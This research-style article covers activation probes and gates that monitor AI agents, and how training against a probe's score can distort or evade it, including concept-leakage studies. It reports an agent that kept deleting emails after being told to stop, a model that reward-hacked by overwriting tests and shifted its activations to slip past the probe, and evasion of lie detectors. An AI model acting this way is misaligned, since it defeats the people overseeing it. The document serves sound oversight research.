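# Keeping an internal monitor honest when it is trained together with the component it controls

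## Internal monitors, gates and joint training

An internal monitor is a classifier that takes the numbers a neural network computes as it runs and turns them into a score for one property, such as whether a request is malicious. Developers use the score to watch the network or to control it. They usually control it with a gate, which withholds an action when the score is high. The score can become unreliable when developers train the monitor, or the model whose numbers it uses as input, on an objective that depends on the score. Instead of tracking the property, the score may drift towards whatever value helps the main task, even though it is still labelled as a measure of that property.

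### Activations, probes and gates

A language-model agent might be tidying a user's files. In the morning, the user allows it to delete old drafts. At noon, the user tells it not to delete anything more. At two o'clock, the agent is still working through its list and writes another delete command. This command looks exactly like the morning's commands, and only the conversation history makes it forbidden.

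As the model processes that conversation, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). These numbers are the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a named property from them. The simplest kind is linear:

g = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. To fit the probe, engineers collect conversations, label each one "revoked" or "not revoked", and adjust w and b until g is high for the first group and low for the second. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) fitted probes in this general way to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google now runs such probes in its Gemini products. Probes are appealing mostly because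 they add almost nothing to the cost of running the model, which computes its activations anyway. The best probes in the paper matched language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The paper also found that probes became less reliable when the inputs changed, such as from short prompts to long ones.

The gate is the rule that turns the score into a decision. In the example, it blocks the delete command whenever g exceeds a threshold τ. The gated component is the part of the system that issues delete commands. A gate can also be a layer inside the network that scales an action down as g rises, which makes the gate easier to train with the rest of the network.

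Something close to the example happened in February 2026. Summer Yue, director of AI alignment at Meta, had told an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for approval. Willison (2026) reproduced the exchange, in which the agent kept running deletion commands after Yue typed "Stop don't do anything". Yue had to run to the computer to halt it. The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's incident record, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). Yue said the inbox was so large that the agent had condensed its working context and lost the original instruction. This matters for probes because they can only detect what is in the activations. A probe would probably find little trace of an instruction that had dropped out of the context, though the later orders to stop may well have left one.

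Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, built a working gate against unauthorized actions. Their probe reads the agent's activations after it has finished reasoning and before it writes the command. They wrote agent tasks in pairs that differ in a single fact, such as a line of policy, so that the same action is allowed in one version and forbidden in the other. To separate forbidden deletions from permitted ones, the probe has to use information about permission. If it were trained only on forbidden deletions and harmless file searches, it could do well by recognizing deletions.

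The fullest version of Fayyazi and colleagues' system rewrites the first flagged action of an episode with a correction applied to the activations, and refers later flagged actions to an approver. On Google's Gemma-4, this cut the share of forbidden episodes that ended in a violation from 70% to 9%, with no loss of authorized work. On OpenAI's gpt-oss, the share fell only from 78% to 60%. A monitor that read the agent's written reasoning prevented about as many violations at the moment of decision, so the internal gate's advantage at that point is mainly its lower cost. They kept the probe fixed throughout and did not train any agent against it.

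### What makes a monitor honest

A monitor is honest, in the sense used for classifiers, if its score still tracks the property it is named for on freshly labelled cases. Honesty here is a measurable relation between scores and labels, and implies nothing about intentions. The labels must come from outside the monitor. For the deletion probe, someone has to read new conversations and determine from the user's messages whether permission was still in effect.

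A probe can detect something other than the property it is named for, even before any further training. Fayyazi and colleagues' probe did not fire on tasks where an attacker had planted instructions signed in the user's name. They suggest that the probe detects whether the model represents an action as unauthorized, and that a convincing forgery changes that representation. The probe worked on these tasks only after they recalibrated it on 29 tasks from the new setting.

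"Tracks" can mean several things, which we can distinguish with a small hypothetical test. Suppose engineers label 200 proposed deletions, half of which came after the user revoked permission. Monitor A gives each deletion one of four scores, and Monitor B always gives half of A's score.

| Score from A | Score from B | Permission revoked | Permission standing | Share revoked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
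| 0.9 | 0.45 | 63 | 7 | 90% |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 21 | 9 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 9 | 21 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 7 | 63 | 10% |
| All cases | | 100 | 100 | 50% |

Ranking is the ability to score revoked cases above permitted ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a revoked case scores higher than a permitted one when each is chosen at random, with ties counting half. Of the 10,000 such pairs in the table, the revoked case scores higher in 8,190 and ties in 1,260, which gives an AUROC of 0.88. Guessing would give 0.5. Halving every score does not change their order, so B has the same AUROC as A.

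Calibration is agreement between the score and the actual frequency. A is perfectly calibrated on this test, because 90% of the cases it scores at 0.9 are revoked. B is badly calibrated, because 90% of the cases it scores at 0.45 are also revoked.

The error rates also depend on the threshold. With the gate set at 0.5, A blocks 84 of the 100 revoked deletions (a true positive rate of 84%) and 16 of the 100 permitted ones (a false positive rate of 16%). B blocks nothing, although its ranking is intact. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would restore B's gate to A's performance, but only someone with fresh labels would know to do this. Changing the threshold can't repair a monitor that no longer ranks revoked deletions above permitted ones.

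Even A might be unusable, because revoked permission is rarer in real use than in a balanced test. If permission had been revoked for one deletion in a hundred, the same error rates would mean about nineteen permitted deletions blocked for every forbidden one caught. Engineers therefore tend to fix a low false positive rate first, often 5% or less, and accept whatever true positive rate results.

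Published monitors can have a high AUROC and still miss many cases or raise too many false alarms at a fixed threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors for language-model agents, a monitor that combined activations with observable features reached an AUROC of 0.957 on one test set. At a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught only 64% of the cases. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) moved probes between 20 subject domains. The average AUROC hardly changed, from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains, but the average gap between the probes' scores and the observed frequencies grew from 0.023 to 0.156. A threshold set for 5% false positives in one domain gave a median of 7% in other domains, and 26–31% at the 95th percentile of domain pairs. Neither result involved training against the monitor. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which studies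 detectors for attempts to get round a model's safeguards, reports changes in ranking separately from changes in the true positive rate at the chosen threshold. Anyone checking a monitor after joint training also needs both figures.

### Four connections between monitor and model

In joint training, or co-training, the main objective can change the monitor, the model it reads, or both, so the term includes cases where the monitor's weights stay fixed. Training lowers a number called the loss, and a gradient gives the direction in which small changes to the weights lower it fastest. Neel Nanda's essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) lists several ways to use a model's internals in training. Four connections matter for monitors that produce a score.

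**The main loss updates the monitor's weights.** Suppose engineers train the file agent and its probe as one network, on how many tidying tasks it finishes. When a blocked deletion leaves a task unfinished, the loss rises and the gradient changes w and b to lower the probe's score, whether or not the user had revoked permission. If the engineers stop the gradient at the probe's input, it cannot change the activations through the probe. The information about permission then stays in the activations, and a newly fitted probe could recover it. Without that stop, the gradient can change the activations too.

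**Gradients pass through a fixed monitor into the model.** Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, trained a small Gemma model on toxic internet comments and added a penalty from a toxicity probe to the ordinary language-modelling loss:

L = L_LM + c · p(h)

Here p(h) is the probe's toxicity score and c sets the weight of the penalty. The probe's weights are fixed, but training can change the model's weights and therefore the activations h. For a linear probe, the derivative of the score with respect to the activations is g(1 − g)w, which gives the exact direction in which to push them. In the deletion example, shifting the activations against w lowers the score even if the agent deletes just as many files, and other directions in the activation space can still encode that permission is gone.

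**The score enters a reinforcement-learning reward without gradients.** In reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at a task, each attempt gets a numerical reward, and training makes attempts with higher rewards more likely. The file agent might gain a point for a tidy folder and lose one whenever g exceeds τ. The probe again stays fixed. Training changes the model using only the total reward for each attempt, not the derivative of the score.

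Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that even a signal this blunt can distort a model's activations. They trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems where it could earn reward by overwriting the tests that graded it, and they used a probe to penalize this. The model first learned to write cheating answers that the probe already misjudged. Later its activations also shifted, so that the probe gave lower scores on the trained model's activations than on the original model's. Developers can run the probe on an unchanged copy of the original model, as one experiment on hallucinations did, so that the trained model's activations don't affect the scores.

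**The probe's scores determine which answers the model is trained to prefer.** In a second experiment, Wehner and Fritz generated five answers to each prompt and labelled the answer with the lowest toxicity score "chosen" and the one with the highest "rejected". They then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. The probe and the preference list stay fixed while the model changes, and the model's new behaviour is not scored during training.

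Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a probe in a similar way to help label data. Their simulated labeller preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time, and the probe flagged suspected lies for a more careful check. They trained models with DPO, and also with reinforcement learning against a reward model fitted to the resulting labels. In the reinforcement learning setup, the probe's mistakes affected the reward indirectly, through the labels, and the model could find them through exploration. Whether training produced honest models depended partly on the probe's true positive rate.

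A related option is to drop flagged attempts from training. When Wong and colleagues did this, they did not see the activations shift around the probe, but the model still found cheating answers that the probe missed.

### Why train on a monitor's score at all

The general form of this worry is Goodhart's law, which Cundy and Gleave quote as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" and trace to a 1975 paper on monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. A score is useful as a measure because it correlated with the property in the data that engineers collected. Training can lower the score either by removing the property, so that the file agent stops deleting once permission is gone, or by breaking the correlation, so that the deletions continue. The score falls in both cases, so a low score is not enough to tell which happened.

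People accept this risk because some properties barely show in outputs. Wehner and Fritz use honesty as their motivating example. A reader often cannot tell from an answer alone whether the model is being truthful, but a probe on the activations can sometimes detect it. Nanda's essay gives another example, which is whether a model behaved well for the right reasons or only because it detected that it was being watched. A reward based on visible behaviour is the same in both cases. People disagree about whether developers should train on internals at all, since the same tools might otherwise provide an independent check on the finished model.

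The other reason is that external checking is expensive. Reinforcement learning needs an enormous number of factual checks, and checking every claim in a long answer takes a capable model with web search. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) paid for such labels on a limited set of examples, fitted probes to imitate them, and then used the probes to supply the reward. They estimated that computing rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,818 with the probes and would have cost about $344,064 with the external grader.

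## How the main objective bends the monitor's score

Engineers who train a monitor together with the rest of a system usually include some labelled examples. Two losses then act on the monitor's weights. One falls when the score matches the labels, and the other falls when the main task goes well. If blocking a deletion leaves the file agent's task unfinished, the two losses are lowest at different scores for the same conversation, and training settles on a score between them.

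A short calculation shows where the main objective bends the monitor's score. The calculation is simplified for illustration and unpublished, although several of its parts come from published work. It covers the case where the main loss updates the monitor's own weights but does not change the activations.

### Where the score settles

Take one proposed deletion, and let p be the true probability that the user has revoked permission, given what the activations contain. If p is 0.5, then half of all conversations that produce these activations are ones with permission revoked. Suppose the gate blocks the deletion with probability g, the monitor's score. The expected main-task loss is then

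(1 − g) · L_allow + g · L_block = L_allow − Δg, with Δ = L_allow − L_block

Δ, the task pull, is how much blocking reduces the main-task loss. If allowing the deletion leads to a loss of 0.2 and blocking it leads to a loss of 0.7, Δ is −0.5, and raising the score increases the main loss. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) starts from a loss of the same form for systems that hand some cases to a human expert. There, the gate selects either the model's loss or the expert's.

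The labelled examples contribute a cross-entropy loss, which averages −p ln g − (1 − p) ln(1 − g) for this deletion. This loss is strictly proper, meaning that its expected value is lowest only when the stated probability equals the true one (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). Without a main loss, the best score is therefore g = p.

The label weight λ sets how much the cross-entropy counts. Leaving out L_allow, which does not depend on g, the total to minimise is

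J(g) = −Δg + λ[−p ln g − (1 − p) ln(1 − g)]

Setting the derivative to zero gives

−Δ + λ(g − p) / (g(1 − g)) = 0

and therefore

g − p = (Δ/λ) · g(1 − g)

J is convex, so it has only one minimum. The left side of the last equation is the distortion, the gap between the score and the truth. It has the same sign as Δ, so a monitor whose blocks hurt the task ends up scoring too low. Its size depends on the ratio Δ/λ, so doubling both the pull Δ and the label weight λ leaves it unchanged.

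The table gives the resulting score for four true probabilities and several strengths of pull.

| True probability p | Δ/λ = 0 | Δ/λ = −0.1 | Δ/λ = −1 | Δ/λ = −5 | Δ/λ = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.280 | 0.163 | 0.052 | 0.028 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.475 | 0.293 | 0.090 | 0.048 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.890 | 0.684 | 0.176 | 0.089 |
| 0.95 | 0.950 | 0.945 | 0.776 | 0.188 | 0.094 |

A pull one-tenth the size of the label weight has little effect, lowering the score of a deletion that is 50% likely to be forbidden from 0.5 to 0.475. When the pull equals the label weight, the same deletion scores 0.29. When the pull is ten times the label weight, a deletion that is 95% likely to be forbidden scores about 0.09, so anyone who takes the score at face value would think the deletion is safe.

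The effect on a gate with a fixed threshold is more abrupt. Putting g = 0.5 into the equation shows that a case now needs a true probability of

p = 0.5 + |Δ|/(4λ)

to reach a score of 0.5. With Δ/λ = −1, the gate blocks only deletions that are at least 75% likely to be forbidden. At Δ/λ = −2 the required probability is 1, and beyond that the gate never reaches 0.5 for any input. More generally, once |Δ| is larger than λ, even a certain case (p = 1) scores only λ/|Δ|, so a threshold τ is out of reach when |Δ|/λ exceeds 1/τ.

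*Wishful Thinking* (Caplin and Leahy, 2019), an economics paper, models a similar trade-off in people. They enjoy looking forward to good outcomes, so they gain by believing those outcomes are likely, but they incur a penalty that grows as their beliefs move away from the evidence. In this model, wishful thinking is strongest when outcomes are uncertain and the differences in payoff are large. The same is true of the monitor model when the pull is weak, since the distortion is then roughly (Δ/λ) · p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. The models differ when the pull is strong. In Caplin and Leahy's model, people remain certain of an outcome if the evidence makes it certain, whereas the cross-entropy allows a monitor to give a certain case a low score if that helps the main task enough.

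The label weight also appears in published systems. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks that first predict features named by experts, such as bone spurs in a knee x-ray, and then use only those predictions to grade the arthritis. Their joint version minimises the task loss plus λ times the feature loss. They chose λ = 1 for x-rays and λ = 0.01 for identifying birds in photographs. The bird model predicted features as accurately as a model whose features they had trained separately.

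When Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01 on the x-rays, however, the features did not match the radiologists' labels well. Replacing the predicted features with the true ones slightly increased the error in the final grade, although the same correction substantially helped their other x-ray models. Much else differs between the two tasks, but the contrast fits the formula, in which the effect of λ depends on the pull it has to balance. Researchers have since measured leakage, the extra task information that such jointly trained scores pick up.

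### Constant and varying pulls

Suppose first that blocking hurts the main task by the same amount in every case. Each score then moves down one column of the table, and the order within a column never changes, so AUROC stays the same.

Monitor A from the earlier test caught 84 of the 100 forbidden deletions at a threshold of 0.5. Under a constant pull of Δ/λ = −1, the 0.9 group's score falls to 0.68 and the 0.7 group's to 0.45, so the gate catches only 63. Lowering the threshold to 0.29, the new score for a case with a probability of 0.5, restores all 84 catches without any new false alarms. Engineers who know Δ/λ can also recover the original probabilities from the scores: p = g − (Δ/λ) · g(1 − g).

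This repair is less reliable when the pull is very strong. At Δ/λ = −10, every score lies between 0 and 0.1, and true probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 produce scores only about 0.04 apart. The ranking is still correct in principle, but small random errors in the monitor could easily change it.

In most tasks, the pull will probably vary from one action to the next. Blocking the deletion of a stray draft barely affects the file agent's task, but blocking a deletion that has to free up disk space before anything else can run may make the whole task fail. Suppose the user has probably not forbidden the draft deletion (p = 0.3) but has very probably forbidden the disk-space deletion (p = 0.9), and that Δ/λ is zero for the draft deletion and −5 for the disk-space deletion. The draft deletion then scores 0.3 and the disk-space deletion scores 0.18, so any threshold low enough to block the disk-space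 deletion also blocks the draft deletion, which the user probably permits.

Suppose the pull on Monitor A is −5 for all 70 deletions in its top group, 63 of which are forbidden, and zero for everything else. The top group's score drops from 0.9 to 0.18, below the group at 0.3, and AUROC falls from 0.88 to 0.71. With a threshold of 0.25, the gate blocks 30 of the 100 forbidden deletions and 30 of the 100 permitted ones, which is no better than blocking at random. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 catches 93 forbidden deletions but blocks 37 permitted ones, compared with 16 before training.

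A pull that varies between cases does not always reverse their order. If the main loss penalizes the agent for forbidden deletions, blocking those deletions reduces the loss. For example, if Δ/λ = 2p − 1, the pull is positive for probable violations and negative for probable non-violations. A case with p = 0.9 then scores 0.94, and one with p = 0.3 scores 0.23. These scores are too extreme, so calibration suffers, but forbidden deletions still rank above permitted ones. The pull is dangerous when it gets more negative among the cases the monitor most needs to flag.

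Engineers can estimate the pull by running the task both ways and subtracting the losses. Lin (2026), in *Revisiting Auxiliary Losses for Conditional Depth Routing*, did this for a gate that saves computation in a small language model. At four of the model's layers, the gate sends half the tokens through the full calculation and the rest through an approximation. For individual tokens, Lin ran both routes and recorded how much worse the approximation made the model's predictions over the next few tokens.

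However, such estimates depend on what happens afterwards. Lin assumed that every later layer would run in full, but in actual use those layers also sent half their tokens down the route that uses less compute. Training the gate to match the estimates made the language model slightly worse in all three runs. Lin suspects this mismatch was the reason but could not rule out other explanations. For the file agent, the harm from blocking one deletion also depends on whether the gate will block the next one. Δ should therefore be estimated with the real gate controlling the rest of the run.

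### Where labels are thin

So far the formula has assumed that labelled examples and main-task examples are equally common for every kind of case. In practice, engineers collect labels from one set of conversations and run main-task training on another. Suppose one kind of conversation makes up a share t of the main-task data and a share l of the labelled data. The main loss then acts on it in proportion to t and the label loss in proportion to l, so the effective ratio becomes

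(Δ/λ) · (t/l)

If conversations in which users withdraw permission halfway through a task make up 20% of the agent's training but only 2% of the labels, the main objective's effective pull on the monitor's scores for them is ten times as strong. A harmless-looking Δ/λ of −0.1 becomes −1, and a case that should score 0.5 scores 0.29 instead of 0.475.

Uneven label coverage can also make the main objective's pull on the score vary between cases, even when Δ/λ is constant. Suppose Δ/λ is −0.5 everywhere, but one kind of conversation has a tenth of the labels it should have. A case of that kind with p = 0.9 scores 0.18, while a well-covered case with p = 0.3 scores 0.22, so their order is reversed even though blocking has the same effect on the main objective in both. Adding labels for the neglected kind would restore the correct order. Raising λ enough would too, but it would also slow learning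 on the main task.

Where there are no labels, l is zero and only the pull is left. In the model, a negative pull drives the score to 0 and a positive one drives it to 1, regardless of the truth. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because its guarantee, which Waghmare and Ziegel state for predictions that depend on an input, holds only for inputs that occur in the data. A second anchor, such as a penalty for moving away from a trusted earlier monitor, can still influence the score in these cases.

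Missing labels can change what a score measures even when the main task rewards correct decisions. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe a self-driving car with internal detectors for pedestrians and red lights and a rule to stop for either. Engineers train it only on whether it stops correctly. Its red-light detector can learn to fire for pedestrians too, and the car still makes every stopping decision correctly. The fault shows up only when someone reuses the detectors under a new rule, such as one that lets the car pass a red light in an emergency if nobody is on the road.

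According to Marconato and colleagues, whether such mix-ups can occur depends on the coverage of the training data, the rules, the range of functions the network can learn, and the loss. Combining several remedies may not be enough either. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) found that even with multiple remedies, existing methods often failed to meet the conditions for recovering the intended concepts.

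Real monitors generalise, so labels for one kind of conversation partly determine the scores for others, to a degree that depends on the property being monitored. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained sets of probes on frozen models to detect three properties: whether a situation was high-stakes, whether a reply was harmful, and whether a reply followed the user's instruction. Checkervarty then trained each probe on a single kind of conversation and tested it on the others.

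| Property | AUROC on other kinds, generated conversations | AUROC on other kinds, real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Instruction followed | 0.80 | 0.59 |

On real conversations, what an instruction probe learned from one kind of example barely carried over to other kinds, where it did only a little better than guessing. Instruction following was not especially hard to learn within one kind. For all three properties, a typical probe needed only about 7 to 17 examples of the right kind to get half of its eventual improvement.

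Checkervarty's probes were trained without a main loss, so the experiment does not measure how much one would distort a monitor's score, but it does indicate where a main loss could easily do so. Whether a user has withdrawn permission is arguably closer to instruction following than to high stakes, because it depends on how an action relates to an earlier message. If so, engineers would need labels for each way users withdraw permission, including a flat "stop", a narrower request and a change of plan. Even a large set of labels covering only the first would leave the score open to distortion in the other two cases.

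### Where the model breaks down

**The task effect may not be linear in the score.** The term −Δg suits a gate that blocks with probability g or scales an action down gradually. A hard gate changes the main loss only when the score crosses the threshold. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) analysed the human version of this problem. A mayor will move a ceremony into a banquet hall if the forecast chance of rain is high enough, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating unless the exaggeration changes the mayor's decision.

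For a monitor with a hard threshold of 0.5, the best response to a negative pull is to leave most scores honest and move some from above the threshold to just below it. For a case with p = 0.9, this move improves the combined objective once |Δ|/λ exceeds about 0.37. At 0.69, it does so even for a case with p = 1, and the gate stops blocking altogether. A hard gate can therefore fail with a weaker pull and smaller score changes than the linear model predicts.

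Training may not find this solution, because a hard threshold has zero gradient almost everywhere. Lin's gate avoids the problem by making hard choices while passing gradients back as if the choices were gradual. With that method, the pull acts on scores far from the threshold, much as in the linear model.

Boutilier's remedy is to pay the forecaster for accuracy and deduct whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. If the mayor knows that gain only approximately, the forecaster's possible misreport grows with the mayor's uncertainty and shrinks as the penalty for inaccuracy gets steeper. For a monitor, deducting the gain means adding Δg back to the loss, which has the same effect as stopping the main loss from updating the monitor.

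**The monitor may not be flexible enough.** The derivation assumes that each case's score can be optimized independently. A linear probe uses the same weights for all cases, so lowering the score of a deletion because blocking it would hurt the main objective also lowers the scores of deletions with similar activations. This can protect an unlabelled case if it resembles labelled ones, but it can also distort the scores of cases where blocking does not hurt the main objective.

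**Training may stop before the optimum.** Where labels are missing, the score falls towards 0 more and more slowly because the gradient shrinks with it. A short run may leave the score much higher than the formula predicts.

Two losses can conflict during training even when the same predictions minimize both. Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, trained models whose predictions feed into a decision, such as how to divide a budget. The prediction loss and the decision loss are both lowest when the predictions are correct, so there is no lasting pressure away from the truth. On the budget task, the two gradients still conflicted most of the time, and the prediction gradient was typically 10 to 1,000 times larger. A monitor taken from the middle of such a run could have errors that more training would remove.

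The pull can also change during training. If the file agent learns to finish tasks without the disputed deletions, Δ moves towards zero and the score can recover. If the main loss can also change the activations, they may come to carry less information about permission, and p may change as a result.

A gate can also be badly calibrated for reasons other than task pull. On a simulated image-recognition task, Verma and Nalisnick examined a jointly trained gate that estimates how likely a human expert is to be right. For 39.4% of the test images, the estimate was above 1, which is impossible for a probability. They attributed this to the softmax, the function that turned the network's outputs into shares of a total. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) instead traces the fault to a symmetry in the loss and corrects it with an asymmetric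 softmax. Both explanations concern the design of the loss, not a main task that gains from a wrong score. Task pull should instead produce the largest errors where blocking most hurts the main task or where labels are scarcest.

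## What jointly trained classifiers encode beyond their labels

The formula with Δ and λ treats the gate as a fixed rule that uses the score only to block or allow an action. In many networks, the part that receives the score is also trained. It can learn to use small differences in the score that are unrelated to the labelled property, and joint training then rewards the classifier for producing them. Information in a score beyond the labelled property is called leakage. Researchers have measured it most thoroughly in concept bottleneck models, such as the x-ray and bird networks described earlier.

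### Three ways to train a concept bottleneck

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The concept predictor takes an input, such as a photograph, and scores each named concept, such as "black wings". The answer predictor, f, takes only those scores, written ĉ, and produces the answer y, such as the species. The training data include both the true concept labels c and the true answers.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. In independent training, engineers fit the concept predictor to the concept labels and fit the answer predictor to the true labels c, without connecting the two until the model is in use. In sequential training, they fit the concept predictor first, leave it fixed, and fit the answer predictor to its scores. In joint training, they fit both parts at once by minimising

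L = L_task(f(ĉ), y) + λ · L_concept(ĉ, c)

As the label weight λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training. At λ = 0, the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer has no assigned meaning. The task loss can change the concept scores only in joint training, so sequential training resembles freezing a monitor before training the component that uses it. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) calls sequential training a compromise, because the answer predictor trains on the same kind of imperfect scores it will later receive, and the concept predictor never learns from the task.

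Koh and colleagues tested the three methods on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts, and on 36,369 knee x-rays, with ten concepts. The table gives bird errors as the share of predictions that were wrong and x-ray errors as root mean square errors. The arthritis grade runs from 0 to 3.

| Training | Species error | Bird concept error | X-ray grade error | X-ray concept error |
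|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.240 | 0.034 | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 0.243 | 0.034 | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 0.199 | 0.031 | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Ordinary network | 0.175 | – | 0.441 | – |

On birds, joint training cut the species error from 0.243 with sequential training to 0.199, closing about two-thirds of the gap to the ordinary network, while the concept error stayed near 0.03. On x-rays, it did no better than sequential training. Judging by these figures alone, joint training seems to help on birds without a drawback and to do no harm on x-rays.

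The differences appeared when Koh and colleagues simulated an expert who corrects the concept scores by hand. If the answer predictor uses each score as a measure of its concept, replacing wrong scores with true values should improve the answer. On x-rays, correcting two concepts lowered the grade error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Before any correction, the independent model did slightly worse than the others. It did best once all ten concepts were corrected, which is unsurprising because its answer predictor had learned from true labels.

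On the bird task, corrections helped the independent and sequential models but not the joint one. This may be partly because the joint model passed on logits, the raw numbers that σ turns into probabilities. A logit has no obvious "true" value, so to correct one, Koh and colleagues substituted a very high or very low value from the training data. A joint model that passed on probabilities responded better to corrections, but its species error before correction rose to 0.224. However, the sequential model also passed on logits, and corrections still helped it.

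### How an accurate score carries extra information

A simple way to look for leakage is to give the model too few concepts and see whether it still predicts well. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained x-ray models with a single concept each, using the same label weight as Koh and colleagues. Predicting the grade from the true value of that concept gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models used only their own prediction of the concept, yet their errors were between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. Each joint model's concept prediction was labelled as one clinical feature but contained most of the network's information about the arthritis. The sequential models' errors, between 0.56 and 0.76, were much closer to those from the true concept.

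Leakage on this scale can coexist with excellent concept accuracy. Suppose that a later component of the file agent receives only the permission score, and that it also needs to know whether someone will need the file tomorrow. That is true of half the files, whether or not the user has revoked permission. Joint training could arrive at these scores:

| | File needed | File not needed |
|---|---|---|
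| Permission revoked | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Permission standing | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so accuracy is 100% and AUROC is 1, and calibration is nearly perfect. But the scores also reveal whether someone needs the file to any component that can tell 0.99 from 0.999. If the activations make permission certain, this code adds only about 0.0055 to the average concept loss. Without the code, the component's predictions about the file would be no better than chance, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.69. The joint loss is therefore lower with the code for any label weight λ below about 125. Scores of 0.999 and 0.9999 would carry the same information and add about a tenth as much loss, so no value of λ rules out such codes in principle. In practice, they are limited by how finely the later component can separate the scores. This is easier with logits, where 0.99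 and 0.999 become 4.6 and 6.9.

The incentive is strongest when the labelled concepts are not enough for the task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) built a dataset around three independent random numbers, where the task was to tell whether at least two were positive. They gave a jointly trained model labels for only two of the three signs. When those two signs agree, they determine the answer, and when they differ, either answer is equally likely. Perfect knowledge of both labels therefore allows an AUROC of at most 0.875, but the joint model reached 0.999.

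Information about the missing sign could reach the answer predictor only through the scores for the other two signs. Mahinpei and colleagues found that each of these scores predicted the missing sign with an AUROC of about 0.75, although the three signs were unrelated in the data. Adding a spare, unlabelled score to carry the missing sign did not solve the problem. In repeated runs, the spare score did not reliably match the missing sign, and it sometimes also encoded information about the labelled signs.

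Joint training may bring no advantage when a task doesn't require information beyond the concept labels. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) compares two versions of agents with concept bottlenecks in a cooking game, one trained jointly and one trained with the gradient stopped between the part that predicts concepts and the part that chooses actions. Both versions earned comparable rewards. The joint agents' concept scores may still have carried extra information, but the agents evidently gained little from any that was there.

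Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, looked for pairs of models that are indistinguishable under ordinary evaluation. They then replaced every concept score with its true value and compared the answer predictor's accuracy with the accuracy of a predictor trained on true values from the start. The last column of the table shows how far the first predictor's accuracy fell below the second's.

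| Dataset | Scores passed on | λ | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Accuracy lost after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated table | Probabilities | 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| Simulated table | Logits | 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| 2D shapes | Logits | 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| 2D shapes | Logits | 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3D shapes | Probabilities | 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
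| 3D shapes | Probabilities | 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

Both 3D-shapes models predict every concept and every answer correctly. But the model with the smaller label weight loses two-thirds of its accuracy when the true concept labels replace its predicted scores, because its answer predictor learned to rely on details of the scores that the labels don't contain.

### Leakage in a frozen classifier

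Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that joint training caused the leakage, which suggests that training the concept predictor without the task would prevent it. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits. Their two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and they removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct label for both concepts was always "no". They trained the concept predictor, froze it, and then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only its two scores. The second network reached 69% accuracy, while the true labels would have allowed only 50%.

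The information comes from the classifier's scores, which depend on how far an input lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". Two digits that are both clearly not 4s still get slightly different scores, and those differences preserve part of the layout of the data. In this experiment, the "4" score largely followed the direction in which the images varied most, and predicting from that direction alone would have distinguished odd from even digits with 86% accuracy. Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage even with concepts they had defined at random, and it grew with the number of concepts.

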